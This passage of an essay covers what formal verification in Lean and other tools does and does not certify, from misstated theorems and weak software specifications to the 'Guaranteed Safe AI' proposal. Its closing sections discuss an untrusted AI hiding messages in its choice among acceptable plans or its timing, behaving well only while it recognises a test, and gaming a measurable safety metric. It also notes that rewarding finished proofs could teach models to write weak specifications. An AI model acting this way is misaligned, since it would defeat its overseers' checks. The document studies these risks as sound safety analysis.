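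Bastounis and colleagues first asked GPT-6 Astra whether the passages matched, and it took about three minutes to describe each discrepancy. They then traced the steps through the code by hand, which they call delicate and highly time-consuming. They didn't examine OpenAI's related proof for the Euler equations (which describe fluids without viscosity) as closely, but they predict that it also contains substantial mismatches.

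The two mismatches mean that the paper still needs ordinary refereeing, which will be slow because the paper is hard to follow, but neither is evidence of a mistake in it. OpenAI describes the repository as containing formalizations of the "results" in the paper. That is accurate for the main theorems but misleading if readers take it to cover every lemma. The difference matters a great deal to someone who wants to learn the method or build on a lemma, but hardly at all to someone who only wants to know whether statement C is true.

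More papers will probably appear in this form. Lance Fortnow observes in Computational Complexity that mathematicians now use Lean as a time stamp, to claim a theorem before writing it up in a way that explains it. Tristan Buckmaster, who worked with Alpöge on related problems, held back a result because its Lean verification was unfinished.

### Is faithful translation impossible?

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program can translate mathematics faithfully in every case. Imagine a textbook with a numbered list of polynomials with whole-number coefficients. The author picks one, p, and defines n as the smallest natural number for which

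p(n, x₁, …, x_k) = 0

has no solution in natural numbers x₁, …, x_k. The author then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

The identity is elementary, but n may not exist. Suppose p is x₁ + x₂ − n. Then x₁ = n, x₂ = 0 is a solution for every n, so there is no smallest n without a solution, and r is undefined. A faithful translator would have to refuse to translate the statement. But Lean's function for the smallest element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. A translation that uses it silently sets n to 0 and r to 1, and Lean accepts the identity.

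To handle every such text, a translator would have to determine whether n exists for each polynomial on the list. This is harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether an arbitrary program eventually stops, which no program can solve. Even if we had a device that solved the halting problem, we could use it only to check whether the equation has a solution for n = 0, then for n = 1, and so on, and if every value had one, the search would never end. Bastounis and colleagues use results on Hilbert's tenth problem, which concerns equations in whole numbers, to show that no cleverer method works when there are at least nine unknowns. A stronger version of their result puts faithful translation beyond every level of a standard hierarchy of unsolvable problems.

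This is a good reason to distrust anyone who claims to have a translator that always works, but it has little bearing on whether OpenAI's version of statement C is faithful. Unsolvability applies to infinite families of questions. For a single polynomial, we may well be able to prove that n exists or that it doesn't, as we just did for x₁ + x₂ − n.

The difficulty in the example also comes mainly from a missing proof, not from language. The author used a number n without showing that it exists, and a referee would send the text back. A translator could likewise refuse to translate the text until it had a proof that n exists. It would then sometimes reject good texts, but it would never accept this kind of bad one. Bastounis and colleagues agree that a trustworthy translator must sometimes report that it cannot tell. In the terms used for checkers, their theorem rules out a translator that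 is both sound and complete, but not one that is sound and incomplete.

Statement C is also short. Skrivan's draft of both an existence and a breakdown statement took about 40 lines on top of Mathlib, and nothing in it depends on solving an unrelated equation. Experts can compare such a text with the official one line by line.

The example contains one practical warning about default values. Lean assigns 0 to a divergent integral, so a fluid with infinite energy would seem to have energy 0. Skrivan's draft avoids this problem by separately requiring the energy integral to be finite. Without that requirement, solutions with infinite energy would count, which would make statement A too easy to prove and statement C harder, because a proof of C would have to exclude them.

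### Statements that are false, too weak or missing

In his November article for Xena, Kevin Buzzard gives a two-line example of a wrong statement. It defines `FermatsLastTheorem` as the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are natural numbers (ℕ in Lean) and n is at least 3. The statement compiles, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The correct version requires a, b and c to be positive.

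An error like this is fairly harmless because nobody can prove a false statement unless the checker is unsound. The dangerous errors make a theorem too easy. For example, if the definition required a, b and c to be odd, the statement would be trivially true because the sum of two odd numbers is even. Lean would accept a short proof of it under the name `FermatsLastTheorem`.

Buzzard's example takes a moment to check, but the classification of finite simple groups may take weeks. Simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and the theorem lists them as several infinite families and 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification in 2026. The file with the statement imports more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated code. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that matter, including those of the sporadic groups,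 most of which Mathlib lacks. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully.

He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. The proof is evidence against some errors. If a faulty definition replaced one of the sporadic groups with a different group, the real one would be missing from the list, and the claim that the list contains every simple group would be false. But a definition that was too broad and covered many groups at once would make it easier to prove that every simple group is on the list, and only someone reading the definitions would notice.

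In other cases the formal theorem is correct but narrower than the one in the paper. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers. By Buzzard's count, 290 of them came with Lean code, and for about 38 of those, or 13 percent, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One of the papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, in full generality. The main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, a narrower result that Buzzard still calls impressive.

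OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered the main theorems, and Buzzard suspects that the company published before some formalizations were finished. But a reader who learns that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that the code covers its main theorems. Avigad and colleagues add that many of the Lean files differ from their papers in subtle or significant ways. OpenAI withdrew three of the papers over a sign error, and none of those three had Lean code.

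Meta's attempt to translate whole textbooks went worse. In the spring of 2026 the company announced Lean versions of 26 mathematics books, with 45,000 verified declarations. According to Bastounis and colleagues, one Lean user examined a book for which Meta reported formalizing 56 percent of the target statements, and could not find one without a fatal error. Another examined a book on algebraic geometry and found that the parts the system had proved were already in Mathlib. Each looked at only one book, so their findings don't give an error rate for all 26. But Meta had checked the translations for faithfulness, mostly through reviews by other AI systems, and those reviews missed errors that people found quickly.

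The miniF2F benchmark offers a more systematic estimate. It tests AI models on competition mathematics problems stated in both English and Lean. *ProofGate*, by Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu, audited DeepSeek-Prover-V2's published solutions. All 438 proofs passed a strict check of their axioms. But when a language model scored how well the formal statements matched the English ones, 15.2 percent of the items in the test set came out as mismatched. Human experts in an earlier study found a rate within 1.2 percentage points of that. The similar totals are encouraging, but the program and the experts may have objected to different items. If the rate is about right, misstated problems were much more common in this collection than invalid proofs.

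Similar errors occur in formal statements of open problems. Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures is a public collection of Lean statements that mathematicians use to record progress on Paul Erdős's problems and AI companies use to test their models. Yaël Dillies, who reviews contributions, expected users to find most simple misstatements quickly, but admitted in Freeman's discussion to having approved wrong statements the week before. A model that solves a misstated problem has not solved the one Erdős posed. Dillies also noted that AI companies may have a reason to keep corrections private, because their rivals would waste time on the misstated problems.

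### Misleading notation

Even a statement that looks right on the page can mean something else. Sonny, in *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, built seven small Lean files to see which checks catch which tricks. Three of them passed every automated check, including the independent checker nanoda:

- One proves that 2 + 2 = 5 in a number system with only one number, where every number equals every other.
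- One proves that 2 + 2 = 5 after redefining the plus sign so that it adds an extra 1.
- One proves that 1 is prime, using a definition of "prime" that omits the requirement that a prime be at least 2.

The checkers were right to accept all three, because each theorem is true of the objects it mentions. A reader can see the problem only by looking up what "+" or "prime" stands for in the file. Lean has a command that shows which version of addition is in use.

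Comparator, the tool that matched the proof of the Riemann hypothesis with a trusted statement, would expose such a trick if the trusted file used the ordinary plus sign, but not if that file contained the trick too. The Riemann hypothesis had a definition in Mathlib that was three years old and widely read, but for the Navier–Stokes theorem, OpenAI's repository supplies its own files for Comparator, so auditors have to read those files first or write their own.

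### Ways to catch a wrong statement

The usual safeguard is for an expert to read the formal text, and learning to do this takes less time than one might think. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) describes being probably the worst student in a 2025 course on Lean. About ten hours of lessons were still enough for Taylor to later check confidently that AI models had correctly formalized Taylor's own research papers. This is one person's impression, and authors know best what their theorems should mean. Dillies's mistakes with Formal Conjectures show that experienced readers also miss things, especially when reviewing many statements by other people.

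Test lemmas give readers stronger evidence that the definitions are right. These are simple facts that should hold if the definitions are correct, such as the series that determines π in Flyspeck. A test that 1 is not prime would have exposed the faulty definition in Sonny's file. In the Navier–Stokes discussion, Eric Wieser recommended adding formal statements of known results about the equations. An AI system would probably prove these long before it solved the main problem, and would likely run into any mistakes in the definitions along the way.

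It also helps to try to refute the formal statement. Olšák refuted both halves of the January statement in a single evening, and anyone could refute Buzzard's version of Fermat's Last Theorem by substituting zeros. Yang and colleagues include an automated search for counterexamples in their audit. This method works only on false statements, so it cannot find a fault in a theorem that is true but too weak, and it cannot succeed once somebody has a valid proof. The corresponding test for a weak statement is to look for a suspiciously easy proof, such as the one the outward-flowing fluid provides for Skrivan's draft.

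Back-translation means translating the Lean text into ordinary language, preferably without looking at the original, and comparing the result with the original. Bastounis and colleagues object that someone must also check the back-translation, which is no easier than checking the original translation. They are surely right about a proof of thousands of lines. The comparison is manageable for a 40-line statement, but a translator that misreads ℕ as "the positive whole numbers" could make the same mistake in both directions and turn Buzzard's false statement back into a correct description of Fermat's Last Theorem.

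A second formal statement by someone else avoids part of this problem. Skrivan submitted Lean versions of the four Clay statements to Formal Conjectures in January, eight months before OpenAI had a proof. If someone proved in Lean that OpenAI's version of C implies Skrivan's, OpenAI's version could be too easy to prove only if Skrivan's were too.

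## Verified software with bugs: what a specification leaves out

When mathematicians formalize a famous conjecture, they can compare the formal statement with one that people agreed on long ago. Programs rarely have such a statement, so someone has to write a specification, a formal description of what the program should do. A proof covers only what that specification includes.

In early 2026 Kim Morrison, an engineer at the nonprofit that develops Lean, had Claude rewrite zlib, a widely used C library for compressing data, in Lean. De Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, reports that Claude needed little guidance. It wrote a readable version called lean-zip, which passed zlib's existing tests, and then proved theorems about it. The main theorem is that for every compression level and all data smaller than 2³⁰ bytes (about a gigabyte),

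decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

The size limit is a by-product of the proof. Claude used a counter called fuel to bound the number of steps, and the limit guarantees that there is enough fuel. In a later version on Lean's website, the caller chooses a maximum output size, and the theorem covers all data up to that size.

### What the round trip leaves out

This theorem would also hold for a library that compresses nothing, because if both functions returned their input unchanged, compressing and then decompressing a file would still return the original.

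The theorem also doesn't establish that lean-zip writes files in zlib's format. The format sometimes stores the length of a block as two bytes, with the less significant byte first. If Claude had reversed the bytes in both functions, the mistakes would have canceled out and the theorem would still have been true, but no other program could have read the files. The tests are the evidence against such mistakes. A stronger specification would define the format itself, as *An implementation of Deflate in Coq* (Senjak and Hofmann, 2016) does for Deflate, the method at the core of zlib. Senjak and Hofmann found several unclear points in the official standard while doing so.

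The theorem also describes decompression only for data that lean-zip has compressed. An attacker would send something else, such as a damaged file or one designed to expand until it fills the computer's memory. De Moura told an audience in March that Claude had proved the code correct "for every possible input" (de Moura's talk *Lean*, 2026). The theorem covers every input to the compressor within the size limit, but not every input to the decompressor.

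### The bugs in and around lean-zip

In April, Kiran Gopinathan used Claude to search the verified program lean-zip for bugs by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes the experiment. Gopinathan removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude would not find signs that the code was verified and stop early. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours and wrote 48 files by hand, modeled on known attacks on zlib. After more than 105 million runs, it had found two bugs.

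One bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives, about which Claude had proved nothing. A ZIP file's header gives the size of the compressed data, and lean-zip requested that much memory without checking it against the file's actual length. A 156-byte file whose header gave a size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) crashed the program.

The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting C++ code that compiled Lean programs use. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes of memory. But it computes this sum with 64-bit numbers, which start again from zero at 2⁶⁴. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum should be 2⁶⁴ + 23, but the runtime gets 23. It then reads the file into this space and may overwrite the memory beyond it. Another 156-byte ZIP file could trigger this error, which affected every version of Lean 4 up to then.

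Both attacks on lean-zip depended on an archive header with an impossible size. Proving that the program never requests more data than the file contains would have required Claude to add the missing check, which would have blocked both attacks. The runtime error would have remained for other Lean programs, because a proof about Lean code assumes that the runtime behaves as Lean's logic describes.

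The fuzzers found no memory errors in the compiled Lean code outside the runtime. The round-trip theorem explains only part of this result, since it is not about memory. Lean's rules prevent many such errors even in programs without theorems. 7ASecurity's *Pentest Report* on the ordinary C version of zlib lists five vulnerabilities, including a serious memory overflow. The two searches differed in method and scope, so the counts are only loosely comparable.

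Gopinathan's title started an argument about whether these were bugs in verified software. In a discussion on Mastodon, Weissenbacher (2026) objected that the problems were in unverified code, and that a missing specification is a failure of validation, not verification. Verification establishes that a program meets its specification, and validation establishes that the specification describes what people want. Regehr (2026) understood the distinction but thought that overselling formal methods harms the field more than underselling them. Both positions seem right. The proof did not fail, but a server crash harms users whether the error is in verified or unverified code.

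The documentation for *lean-zip* made more modest claims than the publicity. In it, kim-em warns that an attacker with access to the same computer could redirect a file while the program is extracting it, and advises users to limit the output themselves when they decompress untrusted data in a stream.

### CompCert and three distributed systems

Regehr had encountered this pattern fifteen years earlier, while working with Yang, Chen and colleagues on *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). They wrote a program that generates random C programs, compiled each one with several compilers, and compared the results. If the results differed, at least one compiler had made a mistake. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code at some point.

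One of these was CompCert, a compiler with a proof that the machine code behaves as the source program prescribes. It mishandled this function:

```
int bar (unsigned x) {
  return -1 <= (1 && x);
}
```

The expression `1 && x` is either 0 or 1, and −1 is smaller than both, so the function should always return 1. CompCert's version returned 0 because it compared the values as unsigned numbers, which turns −1 into a very large positive number. This error and five similar ones were in the unverified front end, which prepared the source program for the verified part. CompCert's main developer later extended the proof to cover some of this code.

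Two more bugs came from CompCert's description of the PowerPC processor. An instruction for reserving memory had room for a 16-bit number, but CompCert sometimes put −44,432 there, which does not fit. The description omitted this limit because CompCert's developers expected the assembler, the next program in the chain, to reject such numbers. It did, so no faulty program resulted. The proof was valid for the processor as described, without the limit.

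After these fixes, Yang and colleagues tested a newer version of CompCert for about six years of processor time and found no more wrong code. No other compiler they tested had this result. They had found errors in the optimizing stages of every other compiler, and CompCert's proof covered its own optimizing stages.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three programs that coordinate several servers: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They spent more than eight months looking for errors in the protocols, the rules by which the servers agree, and found none. They did find 16 bugs elsewhere:

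| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification allowed the system to carry out a request twice if the network duplicated a packet |
| Verification tools | 3 | A signal from the operating system could lead IronFleet's tools to approve an incorrect program |
| Code connecting the verified part to the network, disk and clients | 11 | Verdi's server crashed if a client's request arrived in pieces |

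Chapar shows how a proof can depend on a false assumption. Its algorithm assumes a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates by UDP, which can lose or duplicate packets. Suppose one user stores "NA" and then replaces it with "Request". A second user reads "Request" and stores "Reply". If the network then delivers a second copy of the first update, the server applies it again. A third user can now see "Reply" next to "NA", without the request that prompted it, which Chapar was supposed to prevent.

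The connecting code was usually a few hundred lines, a tiny fraction of what the proofs relied on. Fonseca and colleagues warn against generalizing too far from 16 bugs in three research prototypes. They also excluded the operating system, the verifier's core and the hardware, so their study does not show that those parts were free of errors.

### The WPA2 handshake

Security proofs must also describe what an attacker can do and which outcomes count as a breach. WPA2, for many years the standard protection for Wi-Fi networks, begins each connection with a four-message handshake in which a device and an access point agree on a key. In 2005 Changhua He and colleagues at Stanford published a proof that the handshake keeps this key secret and confirms the identity of both sides. Despite this proof, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens broke WPA2's encryption in their 2017 paper *Key Reinstallation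 Attacks*.

When the device receives the third message, it installs the key, starts a packet counter and sends the fourth message. If an attacker blocks the fourth message, the access point treats the third as lost and sends it again. Many devices then installed the same key a second time and reset the counter.

The reset matters because WPA2 hides each packet by combining it with a string of bits computed from the key and the counter. After a reset, the device uses the same string again. Write P₁ and P₂ for two packets, K for the string and ⊕ for the operation that gives 1 wherever two bits differ. The attacker sees P₁ ⊕ K and P₂ ⊕ K, and can combine them:

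(P₁ ⊕ K) ⊕ (P₂ ⊕ K) = P₁ ⊕ P₂

K has disappeared, so an attacker who knows the contents of the first packet, as is often possible with routine network traffic, can work out the second.

The attacker never learns the key, so the attack does not contradict the 2005 theorem. The proof did not model when a device installs the key. Manufacturers fixed the flaw by preventing the reset. In 2020 Cas Cremers, Benjamin Kiesl and Niklas Medinger published a more detailed model that includes key installation and the packet counter, and proved that the corrected protocol resists these attacks.

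### A sorting program that returns nothing

A specification can also be too weak even when it covers the right part of a program. Suppose we want a program that sorts a list of numbers, and specify only that each number in the output is at most as large as the next. The following Lean code satisfies this:

```
def mySort (xs : List Nat) : List Nat := []
theorem mySort_ordered (xs : List Nat) :
    (mySort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) := List.Pairwise.nil
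```

Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order. A program that always returns the empty list meets it, because an empty list has no numbers out of order. If the output must also be as long as the input, a program could still turn 3, 1, 2 into 0, 0, 0. If every number in the output must also occur in the input, it could return 1, 1, 1. The specification has to require that each number occur exactly as often in the output as in the input. Only one list then satisfies it for each input.

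The specification still leaves out speed. A program could meet it by trying every arrangement until it finds one in order, even though 20 different numbers have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ arrangements. The specification also does not determine which of two customers called Smith comes first when the program sorts records by name. Whether that matters depends on what the records are for. In *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods?*, Wayne calls finding the right specification one of the biggest challenges in the field.

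De Moura recommends writing a slow program that is obviously correct and using it as the specification for a fast one. In his talk, he wrote a three-line function that applies an operation to every item in a tree. An AI model then produced 70 lines containing a more efficient version and a proof that it always gives the same result. A simple sorting program could also serve as a specification, and the program that returns nothing would fail immediately. But an error in the simple program would carry over to the fast one.

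Experts' specifications also contain such errors. Cryspen, which develops verified cryptography, wrote in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (February 2026) that nobody had yet found a bug in its verified code. Symbolic Software (2026), which was in a dispute with Cryspen, replied that it had found three: two in the mathematical specification of ML-KEM, a method for exchanging keys, and one in a proof that Cryspen's documentation called complete. Proving that code matches a wrong specification only confirms that the code contains the same mistake.

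### AI-written proofs and specifications

Proving software correct used to take much longer than writing it. According to ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026), the developers of seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and programming. The same post reports that by July 2026, several AI models could prove strong properties of a small program in about 20 minutes.

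The program in question builds a table for decoding files in Zstandard, a compression format. Each row of the table is a state and contains a symbol, the number of bits to read next and a starting value that, together with those bits, gives the next row. The theorem is that whenever the program produces a table,

1. the table has the right number of rows
2. each symbol has the right number of rows
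3. every row leads only to rows that exist
4. for each symbol in use and each row of the table, exactly one of the symbol's rows can lead there

These facts allow a fast decoder to leave out many safety checks. But a program that never produced a table would also satisfy the theorem. So would one that built the correct table and then shuffled its rows, because none of the four properties depends on row order. A decoder using the shuffled table would turn ordinary Zstandard files into nonsense. The official description of the format includes three sample tables, which the author used as tests. These tests rule out both faulty programs, which the theorem allows even though it covers every input.

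Benchmarks from 2025 measured proofs and specifications separately. In *VERINA*, Zhe Ye and colleagues gave AI models 189 programming tasks in Lean. The best model in the first release, OpenAI's o4-mini, wrote correct code for 61.4 percent of the tasks in one attempt and successful proofs for 3.6 percent. Of its specifications, 51.0 percent excluded wrong results and allowed right ones. The rest include specifications that were too weak, too strong or unusable, so at most 49 percent were too weak. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues supplied the specifications and asked models for code with a proof. The models succeeded on 27 percent of the tasks in Lean and 82 percent in Dafny, a language that automates much of the proving.

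The low scores for proofs are out of date, as lean-zip and the Zstandard example show. Specifications may improve more slowly because they are harder to check automatically. Lean rejects a faulty proof, but a weak specification produces no error and makes the proof easier. Rewarding a model for finished proofs could therefore teach it to write weak specifications, like the one that the empty list satisfies, unless someone else writes or tests them.

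### Proof-carrying code

Specifications are easiest to get right when they require little. George Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) applied this idea to programs from untrusted senders. For example, a user might want to add a fast filter for network packets to an operating system, where a faulty program could overwrite any part of the memory. The method has five steps:

1. The receiver publishes a safety policy, which specifies the memory that a program may read or change and what it may assume when it starts.
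2. The sender derives a logical formula from the program's machine code. If the formula is true, the program obeys the policy.
3. The sender proves the formula and sends the proof along with the program.
4. The receiver derives the formula again from the program that arrived, and a small checker confirms that the proof establishes that formula.
5. If the check succeeds, the program runs at full speed, without further safety checks.

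The proof is a certificate in the same sense as a SAT solver's log. If someone alters the program in transit, the receiver derives the formula from the altered version, and the original proof will usually fail the check. If it still passes, the altered program is safe too.

Take a program that adds up the n numbers in an array a:

```
i = 0
while i < n:
    total = total + a[i]
    i = i + 1
```

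The policy allows the program to read a[i] only if 0 ≤ i < n. The sender adds a note that i is never negative at the start of a round, and the formula then has three parts:

- 0 ≤ 0, so the note is true at the start
- if 0 ≤ i and i < n, then 0 ≤ i < n, so the program may read a[i]
- if 0 ≤ i and i < n, then 0 ≤ i + 1, so the note is still true in the next round

All three are easy to prove. But if the programmer had made the common mistake of writing `i <= n`, the second part would be "if 0 ≤ i and i ≤ n, then 0 ≤ i < n", which is false when i equals n. No proof would exist, so the receiver would refuse the program.

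This works well for memory safety because the receiver doesn't need to know what the program is for. One short policy serves every program, so it is worth examining very carefully. The proof is about machine code, so nobody has to trust the sender's compiler. The receiver still has to trust the program that derives the formula, but in 2001 Andrew Appel proposed a version that removes this requirement by proving safety directly from a description of the processor.

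A program can pass the safety check and still be useless, for example by ignoring the array and returning zero. Even a narrow policy can have gaps. A program that never releases memory satisfies a rule against using memory after releasing it, but it can use up all the computer's memory. The receiver of a packet filter may tolerate a wrong answer as long as the filter cannot damage the system. Users of a compression library or a compiler also need the right answer, so they need a longer specification.

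### Objections to program proofs

Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that proofs would never give people the confidence in programs that they give them in theorems. Mathematicians come to trust a theorem because other people read its proof, explain it to colleagues, simplify it and use it. Nobody would do this for the proof of a program, which is long and dull. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis imagined a programmer who submits 300 lines of code and gets back a 20,000-line proof and the message "VERIFIED". They also argued that specifications of real programs would themselves be long and intricate, and that programs change too often for proofs to keep up.

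The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra dismissed the article as a political pamphlet from the Middle Ages. A more useful reply is that a proof nobody reads can still be reliable if a small program checks it, as Flyspeck demonstrated for the Kepler conjecture. The article's estimate of a proof's length was not absurd, since seL4 has more than 20 lines of proof for each line of C. But length matters less when a machine writes and checks the proof. Changes to the program also matter less if an AI model can repair the proof in minutes, though ImperialViolet cautions that this may not work for larger systems. *A Clever Way to Find Compiler Bugs* (2019), a post on a blog that Lipton helps to write, even repeated the praise for CompCert's "apparent unbreakability".

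The objection about specifications has held up better. De Moura expects AI models to write code and proofs and even to draft specifications, but says people must still read the specification and confirm that it matches what they meant. This is a social process of the kind De Millo, Lipton and Perlis described, applied to the specification instead of the proof. The public argument over lean-zip was one example. Much verified code may never get such attention. Leangineering's *I built the RealWorld app in Lean 4* (2026) describes a web application that Claude Code wrote almost entirely, with theorems about only a few parts. It warns that code without a theorem is only as reliable as its tests, and that few people have read the new libraries the application uses.

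The philosopher James Fetzer made a different objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He argued that people can prove theorems about an algorithm because it is abstract, but a running program is a physical process, and only observation can establish how a machine behaves. He concluded that no proof can guarantee what will happen when a program runs.

Ten computer scientists wrote an angry letter to the journal accusing Fetzer of misrepresenting their field. They said verification researchers already knew that proofs do not cover physical hardware. In 1989, Avra Cohn, who had helped verify the design of the Viper microprocessor, agreed with much of Fetzer's argument. She wrote that a proof can relate two descriptions of a device, but neither description is the device itself. Calculating the load on a bridge has the same limitation and is still worth doing.

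Fetzer's distinction does explain the errors in Lean's runtime and in CompCert's description of the PowerPC. In both cases the proof was about an idealized machine that differed from the real one. But developers could correct the runtime or the description once they knew about the difference, and testing is a good way to find such differences. Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tests that skips the verified code and concentrates on its connections to everything else, and it detects 13 of the 16 bugs they had found.

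## Guaranteed safe AI: claims that have no checkable certificate

Engineers can compare a processor with its description and correct the differences. An AI system that runs a power grid or designs drugs also affects people, markets and living cells, which nobody can describe so precisely. Even so, seventeen researchers, among them Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, want to extend certificates to such systems. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a design with three parts:

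- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects in terms of that model
- a verifier, which establishes that the system meets the specification in the model, ideally with a proof that others can check

The AI does not act on the world directly, because its outputs take effect only if the verifier approves them.

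Suppose two power lines supply a town, and each can carry 100 megawatts. An AI system proposes to switch one off for repairs. In the world model, the town's demand stays between 60 and 90 megawatts, and the specification is that no line may be overloaded. The proof is that 90 is less than 100. If a heat wave then raises demand to 110 megawatts, the remaining line overloads, even though the proof contains no error.

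Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part of their proposal by how much safety it would provide. World models range from opaque simulators, through causal models that human experts have audited, to models verified against the laws of physics. Verifiers range from improvised tests to formal proofs, and only the top three of their eleven grades give the strong guarantees the proposal calls for.

### Proofs from an untrusted AI

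*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) makes the most ambitious case for this approach. However intelligent an AI becomes, it cannot prove a false statement, and cheap, reliable hardware can check its proofs. People could therefore use a drug design or flight plan from an AI that nobody understands, or even from a hostile one, as long as the design or plan came with a proof of safety. Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that this is the only path to guaranteed control of AI that equals or exceeds human abilities.

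This is the same argument that made Cole's motives irrelevant, except that the claim being checked is "safe" instead of "composite". We no longer have to trust the AI, but we do have to trust the world model and the safety specification.

Testing cannot give the same assurance. Dalrymple and colleagues note that ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. An AI system might also recognize a test and behave well only while it lasts. The paper compares AI with civil engineering, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better theory has since cut the failure rate to less than 0.4 percent per decade. But bridge builders also rely on safety margins and inspections, so the comparison supports mathematical modeling more than it supports proof.

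The proposal does not require understanding the AI itself. The rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well, and a world model may likewise be simpler than the AI that acts in it. Another option is to replace the AI's learned procedure with ordinary code. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a toy example in which an automated method extracted an addition algorithm from a neural network and wrote it in Python. His group then used the verification language Dafny to prove that the code adds any numbers correctly, not just those in the training data.

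A solution that meets the specification could still carry a hidden message. If 1,024 plans are all acceptable, the AI's choice among them can convey ten bits to an accomplice. In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Nora Ammann, one of the seventeen authors, suggests requiring a proof that the solution is unique as well as correct. The AI can then only give that solution or decline to answer, which conveys at most one bit. A commenter noted that the time it takes to answer could convey more.

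### Biology, society and the meaning of harm

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even with a world model, someone still has to show that the model matches the world. Dickson (2024) makes this objection in the most detail in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*.

Dickson starts with a successful use of formal verification, by engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, on software for the rover Perseverance's 2021 landing on Mars. This gave them a guarantee against bugs in the software, but not that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk, according to one analysis.

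Biology is much harder to model than a landing. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell of about two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a virus can affect it for years. Society is hard to model for a different reason: someone who gets a chatbot's answer might post it online, put it in a political speech or email it to a stranger, so the modeler does not even know whose minds to model.

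A perfect model would also need data about the present state of the world. In 2024 scientists at Google finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, mapping one person's whole brain would produce about 1.4 million petabytes. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that even with perfect physics, we can't tell whether a molecule is toxic without facts about human cells.

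Someone also has to define harm, which Dalrymple and colleagues call a vague term with controversial edge cases. A rule against false images would not prevent misinformation, because a genuine photograph can mislead people when it appears out of context. Developers could substitute something measurable, such as the number of complaints, but an AI system might then satisfy the specification by discouraging people from complaining. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

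Finally, a buyer has to know that the proof describes the machine in front of them. A DNA synthesizer might contain a defect or a secret back door that isn't in the design. Ammann suggests cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware, but the buyer would then also have to trust the hardware's manufacturer.

### Wider margins and smaller domains

Ammann replies that safety requires less precision than Dickson assumes. A model can put an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature without predicting its exact value. In checker terms, the model has to be sound but need not be complete. This also partly answers the objection about data, because a safe range can replace an exact measurement.

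A cautious model may rule out useful actions. In the power example, engineers could assume a demand of up to 99 megawatts and the proof would still work. If they assumed up to 120, no proof would exist, and the repairs would have to wait. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behavior the same way, by listing possible behaviors and requiring safety under all of them. But a car that had to be safe whatever nearby pedestrians did might never be able to move.

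Guarantees can also be probabilistic. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple case in which the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. If a proof shows that a plan is safe in the model for n steps, the plan is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.001, (1 − ε)ⁿ is about 99 percent for ten steps but only 5 percent for three thousand. The checker can verify the proof and the arithmetic, but ε has to be estimated from evidence about the world.

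The formula also explains why supporters favor short commitments. Ammann describes a design that pairs an advanced controller with a simple, cautious one. The verifier only has to prove, a step or two ahead, that the cautious controller could still take over and restore safety, not that the advanced controller will always be safe. A monitor also switches controllers if observations diverge from the model's predictions.

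Hatfield-Dodds called such monitoring an excellent idea but said it would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. That seems too strong, because the guarantee depends on the model, which the monitor tests. In the power example, the monitor could detect demand rising past 90 megawatts and reconnect the second line. Monitoring would be much less useful for a released virus, since nobody can recall one.

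Ammann limits the proposal to domains that scientists understand well and that chaotic dynamics do not dominate, such as electrical grids and supply chains. She does not consider it promising for chatbots or for problems that depend on what particular people do. Hatfield-Dodds objects that advocates cite such closed domains to argue that the method is feasible, but cite the dangers of advanced AI in general to argue that it is important. He calls the proposal "vaporware" and asks for a demonstration. Ammann's restriction addresses many of Dickson's examples, but it also excludes much of what Tegmark and Omohundro promised.

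### What would certify that a DNA sequence is harmless?

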